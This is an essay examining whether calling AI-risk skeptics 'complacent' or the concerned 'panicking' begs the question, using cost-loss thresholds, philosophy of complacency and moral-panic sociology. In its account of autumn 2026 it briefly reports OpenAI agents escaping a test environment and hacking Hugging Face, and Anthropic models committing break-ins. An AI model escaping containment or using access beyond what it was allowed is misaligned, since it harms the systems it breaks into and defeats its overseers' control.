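# The charge that AI risk skeptics are complacent, and whether it assumes its own conclusion

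## The two accusations in the dispute over AI risk

The dispute over catastrophic AI risk is about how likely artificial intelligence is to kill most people or escape human control, and how much companies and governments should do now to prevent it. Some people think the risk is high enough to need urgent action, and others doubt it. Most of the names the participants use for one another, such as "doomers", "deniers" and "boosters", imply a judgment. This report calls the first group the concerned and the second the skeptics, without judging either.

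Each group also has an explanation for why the other is wrong. Skeptics often say that people worried about AI risk are panicking. Those who are worried often say that skeptics are complacent, in denial, or subject to normalcy bias, a tendency to play down warnings of disaster because life has so far gone on as usual. Both accusations sound like remarks about psychology, but whether either is true seems to depend on how large the risk is, which is what the two groups disagree about.

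### What the two groups disagree about

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that OpenAI's GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point machines will pass human intelligence. A system far beyond that point would be a superintelligence. People worried about AI risk add that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. The system could kill people without hating them. The journalist Jesse Singal, in *Will AI Kill You?*, repeats the stock example of a machine that turns the whole universe, including people, into paperclips.

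Skeptics dispute different steps in the argument for AI risk. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in a passage that Alexander quotes, denies that intelligence is a single quantity that can keep rising. He argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), offers a broader alternative. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species. The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 forecast "AI 2027" describes a superintelligent system exterminating humanity, replied with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply rejects, among other claims, that advanced AI will spread slowly, that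 strict "speed limits" hold back its progress, and that people can keep AI systems under control without solving alignment. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), reduces the dispute to whether AI is normal.

A skeptic in this sense need not think that AI is harmless or that society takes enough care. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, AI as Normal Technology's follow-up to the Princeton essay, calls warnings of extinction sincere but wrong. It also says that the world badly underinvests in protection against catastrophes, and its main example is pandemics. A 2019 report warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. Governments did not prepare. So these skeptics also accuse others of something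 very like complacency, but about a different danger.

### How the dispute became public in autumn 2026

As late as March 2026, discussion of AI risk could seem to have died down. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, recalled that a few years earlier an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures had demanded a pause in AI development. Since then, the Centre observed, people had stopped talking about the end of the world and started using AI for work, school and their children's birthday parties.

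In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. According to Singal, OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it. Anthropic, its main rival, soon disclosed break-ins by its own models. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* says that AI safety researchers largely saw these events as an alignment crisis that would grow as agents became more capable, while cybersecurity practitioners largely saw them as the result of companies skipping basic precautions.

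On September 8, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage in building a language model. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Skeptics had long suspected AI companies of advertising the danger to make their products seem all-powerful, but Coxon insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, summarizing an interview he gave to Axios, reports that he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested,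 which is evidence that he is sincere but not that he is right.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Hubinger added that current models are not an extinction threat, and Coxon told CNN the same, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Both men fear later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them.

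The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) lost some of this detail when it attributed to the "whistleblower" a forecast of more than 10 percent by 2030, which combines Hubinger's number with Coxon's deadline. Whether the public overreacted or reacted too little depends partly on which claim people had heard.

Politicians and executives joined in quickly. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed calls to slow development. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), by October OpenAI had announced a pause in training its most advanced models, and Anthropic had warned investors of an "existential threat to humanity" in the prospectus for its stock market listing.

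Skeptics answered just as fast. Two days after the resignation, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defended Coxon against false stories about his career and credited him with showing what people inside the companies think. He then told readers that they did not need to worry about extinction by 2030. A skeptical writer in Prospect found it odd that "the current panic" should follow from claims the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made in a 2014 book. The computer scientist Cal Newport doubts claims about superintelligence, but he still called for outside intervention in the companies in response to the Anthropic statements. He argued that the companies were running reckless experiments in pursuit of an imagined utopia.

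Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined, and the two exchanged open letters instead. In his letter, Alexander first answers Pinker's arguments and then moves on to "directly impugning your honor". Pinker (2026) replied at length on November 23 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, where he again disputed forecasts of an AI doomsday.

### One example of each accusation

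The online magazine Persuasion published a clear example of the charge of panic in 2026. Andrea Miotti had argued there for an international treaty to ban superintelligence. A writer whose computing career began near the start of the computer revolution replied, calling the scenario a science fiction trope. He says the "doomers" have built a "terrifying fantasy" from false assumptions, and that it could drown out more sober public discussion.

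He says the fear rests on three claims that are mostly or entirely false: that intelligence can be measured and compared between humans and machines, that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit, and that they will develop goals of their own. He disputes the second by arguing that nearly all real processes reach a steady state and stop improving. He also accepts that AI can be dangerous and wants government standards for powerful systems. His accusation depends on his argument about the risk, so a reader who accepts the three claims has no reason to call the fear a fantasy.

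Other skeptics use the word "panic" more gently. *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, an editorial in The Korea Times of October 12, 2026, calls the public's alarm "understandable" and says the summer's incidents "argue for prudence more than panic".

The historian Rutger Bregman makes the opposite charge directly in his 2026 essay *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, writing, "I think we're sleepwalking through the most important shift of our lifetimes." He uses the word "denial" rather than "complacency", and applies it to his own side, the political left: "The deniers are us." He compares AI skeptics to climate deniers, who in his account retreated from "it isn't warming" to "it isn't our fault" to "it won't be that bad" while carbon dioxide levels kept rising. AI skeptics, he says, have likewise retreated from "it only imitates" to "no serious business uses it" to "it's a bubble" while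 the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete kept doubling.

Much of Bregman's evidence concerns what AI can do and how much money it earns. A skeptic could accept all of it and still doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they grant that a normal technology can transform a society. Bregman also describes dangers, including engineered viruses and an extreme concentration of power, but he rejects a moratorium and calls instead for more expertise in government, for treaties and for more building in the democracies.

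People worried about AI risk also make the charge in more clinical terms. The campaign group PauseAI lists normalcy bias among the reasons most people "will instantly dismiss the idea" of extinction from AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that even scientists "are in denial about how hard the alignment problem is". Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, quotes that line.

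Some of the people accused of complacency are not skeptics. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, criticizes many heads of AI companies for acknowledging the danger and carrying on. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, who herself doubts the forecasts of extinction, told The Irish Times that tech executives with fortunes and bunkers might think they are safer than they are.

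### What the terms mean

A moral panic is an episode in which the press, politicians and other authorities come to treat some group or condition as a threat to society's values, and react far more strongly than the threat deserves. The sociologist Stanley Cohen introduced the term in 1972. His case was the Mods and Rockers, British youth groups whose disturbances at seaside resorts drew an outcry that now looks out of all proportion. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, lists the five features by which the standard textbook, by Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda (1994), identifies one:

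- concern: some event or conduct causes anxiety;
- hostility: the public comes to see those responsible as "folk devils";
- consensus: the reaction is broad and unified;
- disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses;
- volatility: the alarm arrives suddenly and can vanish as fast.

Writers on AI mostly use "panic" in its ordinary sense and do not go through this list. Their usage shares only the fourth feature with that of the sociologists, who have disagreed about how anyone could establish it.

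Normalcy bias is the tendency to disbelieve or play down a warning of disaster because nothing of the kind has happened so far. Suppose engineers stop the small floods that used to reach a valley every few years. Families build houses on the flood plain, and when someone warns of a much larger flood, the families point to the dry years.

Complacency is broader than normalcy bias. It means worrying less about a danger, or doing less about it, than the danger warrants, whatever the reason. The Indian Express editorial *AI can kill humanity in a decade?* illustrates the public's indifference to Coxon's warning with the example of a smoker who knows the harm and smokes anyway. Normalcy bias does not explain the smoker's behavior, because he believes the warning.

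Circular reasoning, or begging the question, means relying on a conclusion in order to prove it. For example, a man might say he knows his brother never lies because his brother told him so. Both accusations about AI can be circular. Someone might argue that the danger should be taken seriously because skeptics doubt it only out of denial. But a listener can tell denial from reasonable doubt only by first deciding that the danger is real. The argument that the risk must be small because the people worried about it are panicking has the same fault.

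### The missing measure

Some mistakes about risk are easy to show. In *AI could possibly end humanity* (Broad and Metz, 2026), James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, says that "we tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones". His example is that people think flying is more dangerous than driving, when it is not. Anyone can check this by counting deaths in the air and on the road, and can then judge how much fear is reasonable and who has too much.

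Hammitt applies the remark to AI, which people neither understand nor feel they control. A skeptic could use it to explain the alarm of September 2026, and someone worried about AI could use the other half of the same sentence to explain why daily chatbot users have stopped minding AI. Nobody has a count of past AI catastrophes that would show which of them is right. "Panic" means too much concern and "complacency" too little, so using either word requires a measure of the right amount. The obvious measure is the size of the risk, which the accuser and the accused disagree about.

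## Working out what a charge of complacency claims

The smoker in The Indian Express's editorial already believes that smoking is dangerous, so nobody needs to look up how many smokers die to see what is wrong with his behavior. But if a smoker thinks cigarettes are harmless, his doctor would have to produce the death rates to show that he is complacent.

People who call someone complacent may have either smoker in mind, or a third who has never thought about the risk. The word "panic" is just as ambiguous.

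### Three meanings of each charge

The fault may lie in a person's estimate of the danger, in what they do about it, or in how they reasoned.

| Where the fault lies | "You are complacent" | "You are panicking" |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | You think the danger is less likely than it is | You think the danger is more likely than it is |
| Action | You do less than your own estimate calls for | You do more than your own estimate calls for |
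| Reasoning | You reached a low estimate by careless or wishful thinking | You reached a high estimate by careless or fearful thinking |

These faults can occur separately. Someone who has never read anything about AI may guess the risk correctly, and a careful researcher may get it badly wrong. Either may then fail to act on their estimate.

The accusations made in 2026 fall in different rows of the table. The writer in Persuasion who called the fear of superintelligence a fantasy was mainly attacking an estimate. PauseAI's complaint that most people "instantly dismiss" the idea of extinction is about reasoning. Critics who fault AI executives for carrying on despite acknowledging the danger are objecting to what the executives do. When Yudkowsky and Soares say that scientists are in denial about how hard alignment is, they claim both that the scientists underrate the difficulty and that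 they do so because they would rather not face it.

Accident investigators have had similar trouble with the word. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety firm Aerossurance, describes a 2012 paper by Gemma Innes-Jones, who thought investigators should stop using the label because it was ill-defined. She wanted them to ask whether a worker had failed to perceive a risk, or had perceived it and tolerated it. The article also describes a near miss on a railway near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A maintenance team had walked back from its work site along a line open to trains without incident, so it assumed it could do the same after lunch, which looks like a failure to perceive the risk.

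A person can tolerate a risk without being inconsistent. A mountaineer may know exactly how dangerous a climb is and think it worth the danger. He accepts more risk than most people would, but he does not act against his own judgment. To show that someone does less than their own estimate of the risk calls for, an accuser has to rule out that the person simply values things differently.

The philosopher Jason Kawall gives a much stricter definition in *On Complacency* (2006). He describes a complacent person as someone who, through their own fault, overrates how well they are doing at something. This makes them too satisfied with themselves, so they lose the desire to improve and do too little. An AI company could be complacent in this sense by overrating its safety tests or underrating how much testing its models need.

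Kawall does not count an honest mistake as complacency. He imagines a hard-working woman who gives large sums to a respected charity, where an employee steals the money. She wrongly believes that she has helped people, but it would be strange to call her complacent. By the same standard, a skeptic who studied the evidence responsibly and still underestimated the risk from AI would be wrong without being complacent. Vanity is not complacency either. Another of Kawall's donors is absurdly proud of giving $1,000, but she plans to give $1,500 next year, so she is still trying to do better. Kawall also would not count the smoker who knows that smoking is harmful. A person who knows that they ought to do more and doesn't is weak-willed and usually feels guilty, whereas a complacent person feels fine.

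Kawall also discusses an example from the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford. A shipowner is about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship and doubts that it is fit to sail. He talks himself out of paying for repairs by recalling how many voyages it has survived. Clifford thought the owner would be just as guilty if the ship arrived safely, because his fault is in his reasoning. Kawall thinks this owner deceives himself, since he had to push his doubts away, and that it would be a case of pure complacency if the doubts had never troubled him.

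People arguing about AI rarely use the word this carefully. But Kawall's definition is a useful warning to anyone making the charge, because proving that someone misjudged the risk does not show that they did anything blameworthy.

### The action threshold

A small calculation with invented people and numbers shows which of these charges depend on the true size of the risk.

Suppose that a disaster would cost 100 units, and that a precaution costing 1 unit would halve the loss to 50. The precaution saves 50 units if the disaster happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the probability of disaster is *p*, the precaution saves 50 × *p* on average, and it is worth buying when that comes to more than 1. This happens when *p* is above 2 percent, which is the action threshold for this precaution. In general:

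action threshold = cost of the precaution ÷ (share of the loss it prevents × size of the loss)

When a precaution prevents the whole loss, the threshold is the cost divided by the loss. Weather forecasters call this the cost-loss ratio, and Stephenson (2025) uses it to study how well warnings of severe events reduce losses.

Ann and Ben both do nothing about the danger. Ann puts the probability of disaster at 0.4 percent, and Ben at 5 percent. Clara agrees with Ann's figure and Dan with Ben's, but Clara and Dan both demand the precaution.

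| | Own estimate | Average cost of doing nothing, by that estimate | Average cost with the precaution, by that estimate | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.2 | Nothing |
| Ben | 5% | 5 | 3.5 | Nothing |
| Clara | 0.4% | 0.4 | 1.2 | Demands the precaution |
| Dan | 5% | 5 | 3.5 | Demands the precaution |

Ann's inaction makes sense by her own figures. Anyone who calls it complacent has to show that the true probability is above 2 percent, not just above her estimate of 0.4 percent. If it were 1 percent, Ann would have underestimated the danger by more than half, but the precaution would still cost more than it saved.

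Ben is complacent by his own estimate, because he expects to lose 5 units on average by doing nothing and could cut that to 3.5 by taking the precaution. This criticism doesn't depend on the true probability. If that turned out to be a tenth of a percent, Ben would have been better off without the precaution, but only by luck.

Clara's case is the reverse of Ben's. She wants to spend 1 unit on a precaution that she estimates will save 0.2 on average. By that estimate she is overreacting, even if the true risk is high enough to justify the precaution. Dan is consistent, so someone who accuses him of panic has to show that the true probability is below 2 percent.

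So a charge against Ann or Dan, unlike one against Ben or Clara, depends on the number that the skeptics and the concerned disagree about, which is why such charges easily become circular. This arithmetic doesn't show whether any of the four reasoned well. That takes evidence about how each of them formed their belief, since Ann may have reached 0.4 percent after reading both sides for a year, or by noting that no machine has wiped out humanity yet.

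In some fields researchers can work out how much checking is enough. Psychologists who study pilots and other operators use "complacency" to mean checking an automatic system less often than one should. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) note that some researchers would infer complacency only when an operator has made an error. They call this "somewhat circular" because it defines complacency partly by its assumed result. It can also be unfair, since an operator with other work may be right to spend less time watching a machine that hardly ever fails. The alternative they describe is to compare how often an operator checks with the best possible rate.

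*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates such a rate for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. By that standard, people working with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less effectively. Researchers can calculate this rate in a simulator because they decide how reliable the automation is, but nobody can do the same for the danger that Ann is judging.

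### What counts as a person's own estimate

Ben's inconsistency is also harder to prove than the table suggests. The calculation depends on his agreeing about the cost of the precaution, how well it works and how bad the disaster would be. If he thinks the precaution would prevent only a tenth of the loss, his threshold rises to 10 percent, and doing nothing at 5 percent is consistent. An accuser who has heard only Ben's probability does not know enough to call him complacent.

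Executives who say that AI could kill everyone and go on building it can be charged with doing less than their own estimates call for. But an executive's stated probability is not enough to show that he is inconsistent, because he may also believe that if his company stopped, a less careful rival would build the same system a few months later. In his view, stopping would prevent almost none of the loss. His critics can still question whether this is true, and whether he really believes it or only finds it convenient.

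Kawall separates complacency from other faults that also lead people to do too little, and the threshold helps to tell them apart. A resigned person thinks that further effort is futile, so no precaution ever seems worth taking. An apathetic person doesn't care about the loss. A weak-willed person accepts every number in the calculation but still doesn't act, and is the only one of the three who is inconsistent. An argument about probability wouldn't change what any of them does.

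Each precaution also has its own threshold, so it makes little sense to call someone complacent about AI in general. Suppose, in the same invented example, that the 1-unit precaution is a rule requiring companies to report dangerous incidents, and that a complete halt to AI development would prevent 80 percent of the loss but cost 40 units. The threshold for the halt is 40 divided by 80, or 50 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent should support the reporting rule and oppose the halt. An advocate of the halt may call that person complacent, and an opponent of the rule may call them panicked, although their estimate and values have not changed.

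Several people in the real dispute hold mixed positions like this. For example, the writer in Persuasion wants standards but no treaty, and Bregman rejects a moratorium. Before judging whether either of them does too little, a critic would have to say which precaution they should support and what its drawbacks would be.

### Why panic and complacency are not exact opposites

The two charges are nearly opposites in ordinary speech, as the table of meanings suggests, but the technical terms people often use for them describe different kinds of thing.

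A moral panic happens to a society. Of the five features Goode and Ben-Yehuda list, consensus requires more than one person, and volatility describes how quickly public alarm comes and goes. Normalcy bias, by contrast, is a fault in an individual's thinking, so one family on the flood plain can have it while all the neighbors are packing to leave.

Charges of moral panic and normalcy bias therefore require different evidence. Someone who thinks that September 2026 was a moral panic would look at headlines, speeches and bills from that month, and ask whether the public had found a villain. Someone who thinks that skeptics have normalcy bias needs to know how particular people responded to particular warnings. It is also a mistake to assume that a charge against a crowd applies to any one member. Hubinger could have reached his estimate of more than 10 percent by careful argument even if the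 public that heard it panicked.

If a moral panic is a whole society overreacting, its true opposite is a whole society underreacting, which can happen without any normalcy bias. The sociologist Kari Norgaard found that many Norwegians knew about global warming, believed it was happening and worried about it, but did not speak up or act. She explained this partly by social norms and the country's dependence on oil. Doan (2013), in *Climate Change and Complacency*, draws on her work and also locates complacency in shared habits rather than in one person's mind. He describes a driver who buys a hybrid car after seeing that all his neighbors have bought one. The driver has met every standard his suburb sets, but Doan still considers him complacent because he expects to solve a collective problem by improving his own shopping.

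Doan criticizes Kawall's definition, which relies on some accepted standard of how much effort is enough. For climate change, Doan argues, nobody has settled what citizens, companies and governments each owe, so Kawall would have to clear all of them of complacency. Doan wants "complacent" to be "a weighty political charge", comparable to "corrupt" or "cruel". His account allows critics to accuse a whole society without first agreeing on what each member should have done. But he can take the danger for granted, because he starts from dire warnings by climate scientists and from damage that societies already face. A critic who applied his account to AI would need some other way to establish the danger, since skeptics dispute it.

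The charges also differ in how much blame they carry. People who call something a moral panic usually mean that the public has treated its folk devils unjustly. Kawall and Doan consider complacency a vice. Normalcy bias sounds like only a malfunction, so an accuser who switches from "complacent" to "normalcy bias" may seem to be making a more scientific and less insulting claim.

The clinical term "cognitive bias" is less neutral than it seems. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in a review of how human biases might affect AI safety, use a definition of cognitive bias as thinking that reliably distorts some aspect of objective reality. Calling a belief biased in this sense means that it comes from a process that tends to produce errors, but leaves open the direction of the error. For example, they discuss the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever comes easily to mind. They point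 out that this habit can make AI seem more dangerous to people who have seen a film about killer robots. The same habit can also make people underestimate the risk of extinction, because nobody can remember an extinction.

People who make a charge of complacency may also blame the wrong party. Aerossurance quotes two researchers, Moray and Inagaki, who object that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system. Similarly, someone who never worries about AI may have heard nothing about the risk except advertisements and jokes. Their estimate of the risk could be far too low, but it would be harsh to call that a character flaw.

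### The argument from large stakes

The disaster in the invented example was a loss of 100 units. Human extinction would be a vastly greater loss than most of the things people take precautions against, and a greater loss means a lower threshold. If the loss is 10,000 units and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 2 percent to 0.02 percent. Ann, who is still taking no precaution, puts the risk at 0.4 percent, which is now twenty times the threshold. By her own estimate, the 1-unit precaution would save 20 units on average.

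This gives people worried about AI risk a way to argue with skeptics without disputing their estimates. With about 8 billion people alive, a 0.4 percent chance of killing everyone means 32 million deaths on average. The argument is that someone who accepts that figure cannot justify doing nothing by saying that catastrophe is unlikely. If the argument works, critics can replace the charge against Ann's estimate, which nobody can prove, with a charge of inconsistency like the one against Ben.

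Skeptics can answer that the argument assumes a cheap and effective precaution. Suppose that the precaution the concerned want would cost 50 units and prevent only a tenth of the loss, perhaps because some countries would cheat. The threshold is then 50 divided by 1,000, or 5 percent, and Ann's estimate is again well below it. The costs and effects of slowing AI down are almost as uncertain as the risk itself, so in practice the large stakes shift much of the disagreement from the probability of disaster to the cost and effectiveness of the precaution.

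Pinker has long argued that precautions have serious downsides. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, a 2018 blog post by Freitas-Groff, replies to an op-ed in which Pinker warned that false alarms about catastrophe can themselves be catastrophic. Pinker's examples included the nuclear arms race and the Iraq war. He added that humanity has a "finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety", and that constant talk of doom may lead people to give up on the future. If he is right, a precaution can create dangers of its own, and anyone weighing the precaution should count those dangers against it.

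Freitas-Groff answers that talk of danger need not be reckless. Warning about one enemy's nuclear weapons may start an arms race, but discussing gradual disarmament should not. He agrees that resources are limited but says that this point "begs the question", because whether AI deserves some of them depends on whether it is a serious risk. That is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from scarcity alone that AI should get nothing. But money and attention spent on AI can't be spent on pandemics, however large the AI risk is, and Ann is entitled to take that into account.

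A 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, by two longtime critics of environmental doomsaying, makes the related complaint that the fixation on extinction has taken time and attention away from more obvious ways people could misuse AI. In their experience, a close look at how a catastrophe would happen usually turns up familiar dangers and less sweeping remedies. But they accept that the stakes are large, and call a nuclear holocaust enabled by AI "unthinkable" even if some people would survive it. A loss that large would justify cheap, effective precautions even if it were very unlikely, so their argument works better against drastic measures than against modest ones.

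Another reply is that the argument from large stakes proves too much. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. You think he is almost certainly lying, but however small you think the chance is that he is honest, he can name a fortune large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, and most people conclude that the reasoning is wrong somewhere, even if they cannot say where. If a tiny chance of an enormous loss always justified precautions, people would have to guard against every disaster anyone could imagine.

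Another worry is that comparing average costs makes most sense for repeated decisions. A town that has to decide every winter night whether to grit its roads will save money over the years by following the threshold. Stephenson works with repeated forecasts of this kind and calculates both the average total loss and how widely it can vary. Humanity would face extinction only once, so it couldn't average out a mistake over later decisions. This doesn't clearly favor the skeptics, because someone who especially fears irreversible losses would act below the threshold, while someone who distrusts calculations with tiny probabilities would wait until the risk was well above it.

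Freitas-Groff grants that advocates of AI safety used to rely on an argument much like the mugger's, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss. He says this had become much rarer by 2018, and books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* argued instead that the chance of disaster was not that small. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent is far from tiny, but a skeptic who rejects it has no reason to use it in a calculation.

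How well the mugging reply works depends on the skeptic's own estimate of the risk. Someone who puts it at one in a billion can reasonably use the reply, but Ann's estimate of 0.4 percent, or one in 250, is too high for that. Healthy thirty-year-olds buy life insurance against a smaller chance of dying within the year. To defend doing nothing, Ann has to show that the available precautions cost too much or would not work.

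## Telling a circular charge from a sound one

Ann's critics can argue with her about what the precautions cost and whether they would work. They can also just call her complacent, but whether the word adds anything to their case depends on how they use it.

### A circular argument in three steps

Suppose that Eve has not made up her mind about AI, and a friend tries to convince her that the danger is serious. He argues:

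1. Skeptics are complacent about AI.
2. Complacent people underestimate danger.
3. So the danger from AI is greater than skeptics think.

The third step follows from the first two. But if Eve's friend uses "complacent" to mean that the skeptics' estimate is too low, the argument becomes "skeptics think the danger is smaller than it is, so the danger is greater than skeptics think." To confirm the first step, Eve would have to compare the skeptics' estimate with the real danger and see that the danger is greater, which is already the third step. The argument therefore gives her no new reason to believe the third step.

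The friend could say that he meant something else, since "complacent" can also mean reasoning carelessly or doing too little. If he means that skeptics reason carelessly, Eve can check that without knowing how large the danger is, for example by asking which arguments they have read. But the second step is then no longer true by definition, because careless people sometimes overestimate a danger and sometimes get it right by luck. If he means that skeptics do too little by their own estimates, the second step is again not true by definition, because a person can estimate a danger accurately and still fail to act on it.

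The argument is most persuasive when "complacent" changes meaning halfway through. Eve's friend shows her that a skeptic laughed off a warning without reading it, and she agrees that this was complacent. He then concludes that the skeptic has underestimated the danger, and she may not notice that he has given no evidence for that.

Evidence that a skeptic reasoned carelessly is a reason to stop relying on his opinion, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. Suppose Eve put the risk at 3 percent after her own reading, then lowered it to 1 percent because a famous scientist dismissed the idea. If she learns that he never looked at the arguments, she should go back to about 3 percent, but his carelessness gives her no reason to go higher than her original estimate.

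The argument from panic has the same structure:

1. People who fear AI are panicking.
2. People who panic overestimate danger.
3. So the danger from AI is smaller than they think.

Calling the fear a moral panic makes the circularity easier to see, because a moral panic, by the standard definition, is out of proportion to the threat. Anyone who uses the term in that sense has already claimed that the fear is exaggerated. If "panicking" means only that people are frightened and thinking badly, Eve can check whether they are, but people in that state may still be in danger.

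The charge that skeptics are complacent and the charge that people worried about AI risk exaggerate can both be true. If the real risk were 2 percent, a skeptic who said 0.01 percent would have underestimated it, and someone who said 50 percent would have overestimated it. Showing that worried people exaggerate therefore doesn't show that the skeptics are right.

### The label as a verdict

The same words are harmless when they come at the end of an argument about the risk:

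1. The evidence puts the risk from AI at 5 percent or more.
2. This skeptic puts it at 0.4 percent.
3. So this skeptic underestimates the risk.
4. He had the evidence in front of him and ignored it.
5. So he is complacent.

Here the accuser has to establish the danger in the first step, with arguments about AI. If Eve crossed out the last two steps, she would have just as much reason to worry. The fourth step is included because, as Kawall points out, an honest mistake is not complacency. A skeptic can run the argument in reverse, first arguing that the risk is tiny and then calling the public's alarm a panic.

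A verdict of this kind depends on its first step, here the 5 percent figure. If the skeptic disputes that figure, the accuser has to defend it, and repeating that the skeptic is complacent doesn't do that.

People who have reached a view about AI risk naturally wonder why intelligent people disagree with them, and "complacency" and "panic" are possible answers. The question is reasonable, but anyone who explains the skeptics' mistake must already have good grounds for thinking they made one. A historian can ask why a general ignored warnings of an ambush only because the ambush took place.

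A charge of complacency that starts out sound can also become circular later. Suppose an author argues for three chapters that AI is dangerous and then, with some justification, calls the skeptics complacent. In the fourth chapter, she dismisses a new objection because complacent people raised it. Her charge depends on the first three chapters, and the new objection may reveal an error in them, so she has to answer it before she can use the charge again.

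### The quarrel over mugging and LSD

Sociologists argued about this problem long before the dispute over AI. In the early 1970s, the British press, police and courts became alarmed about mugging. In *Policing the Crisis* (1978), Stuart Hall and his colleagues called the reaction a moral panic, which they defined partly as an official response "out of all proportion to the actual threat offered".

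The criminologist P. J. Waddington thought they had not shown this. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1986, reprinted in 1995), he argued that Hall's group confused the rate of change with the size of the change when they used official statistics to argue that crime was not getting dramatically worse. If robberies in a city rise from 1,000 to 1,500 one year and to 2,100 the next, the rate of increase falls from 50 to 40 percent, but the number of additional robberies grows from 500 to 600. Waddington concluded that the evidence supported the opposite of Hall's claim.

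His second objection applies to every charge of panic. Hall and his colleagues contrasted the panic with a "sober, realistic appraisal" of crime but gave no criterion for telling the two apart. Without such a criterion, a critic can call any level of concern excessive.

Better statistics would solve only part of this problem. Garland separates the facts about a threat, which he thinks researchers can often establish, from the moral question of how bad it is. Two people may agree on the number of robberies and disagree about how much outrage a robbery deserves. Garland also mentions critics who go further and claim that sociologists never compare a reaction with reality, only with their own picture of it.

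Erich Goode, who helped write the standard list of five features, defended the concept in *Moral panics and disproportionality* (Goode, 2008). He argues that researchers can compare concern with harm, and uses the American alarm over LSD in the 1960s as his test case. In 1966 the head of a New Jersey commission on narcotics called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today" and more dangerous than the Vietnam War. Newspapers falsely reported that six young men on LSD had stared at the sun until they went blind. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a study claiming that the drug damaged chromosomes. The claim spread across the country, but a detailed refutation in 1971 got far less attention.

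Goode also compares LSD with alcohol. Drinkers hallucinate too, and some imagine that they are invincible, but alcohol caused far less outrage in the 1960s. He makes a similar comparison between crack cocaine and alcohol in pregnancy. The claim that crack did unique damage to unborn children turned out to be false, while drinking in pregnancy does lasting harm. He argues that LSD attracted more fear and more efforts at control than things that were as dangerous or worse, not that it was harmless.

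Stanley Cohen gives an even simpler case in his introduction to the 2002 edition of *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972). If researchers find about 200 false asylum claims a year, a newspaper that describes the country as flooded with bogus asylum seekers is exaggerating. Cohen admits that most cases are harder, because people also react to what an event stands for, which nobody can count.

Measurement can also count against a charge of panic. Garland gives the example of Philip Jenkins, a scholar who had spent a decade arguing that various social menaces were overblown. Jenkins set out to debunk fears about child pornography on the internet, expecting to find very little. He found so much, and it was so much worse than he had imagined, that he wrote a book urging the public to worry more.

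### Whether the reply works for AI

Goode's methods work for the parts of the AI dispute that concern the past. Anyone can check whether OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, or whether a newspaper misreported a forecast's deadline. A reporter who described the break-in as the work of a conscious machine seeking revenge would be exaggerating in the way Goode describes.

People worried about AI, however, fear something that has never happened, so a critic of the alarm has no record of harm like the one Goode had for LSD. Comparing AI with other dangers doesn't solve the problem either. To show that the world worries too much about AI and too little about pandemics, a skeptic needs an estimate of each risk, and the worried reject his estimate for AI. Cohen says that predictions are open to scrutiny just as statistics are, and people can indeed examine whether an argument for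 AI catastrophe relies on bad premises. But that means arguing about the risk directly, which the charge of panic was supposed to make unnecessary.

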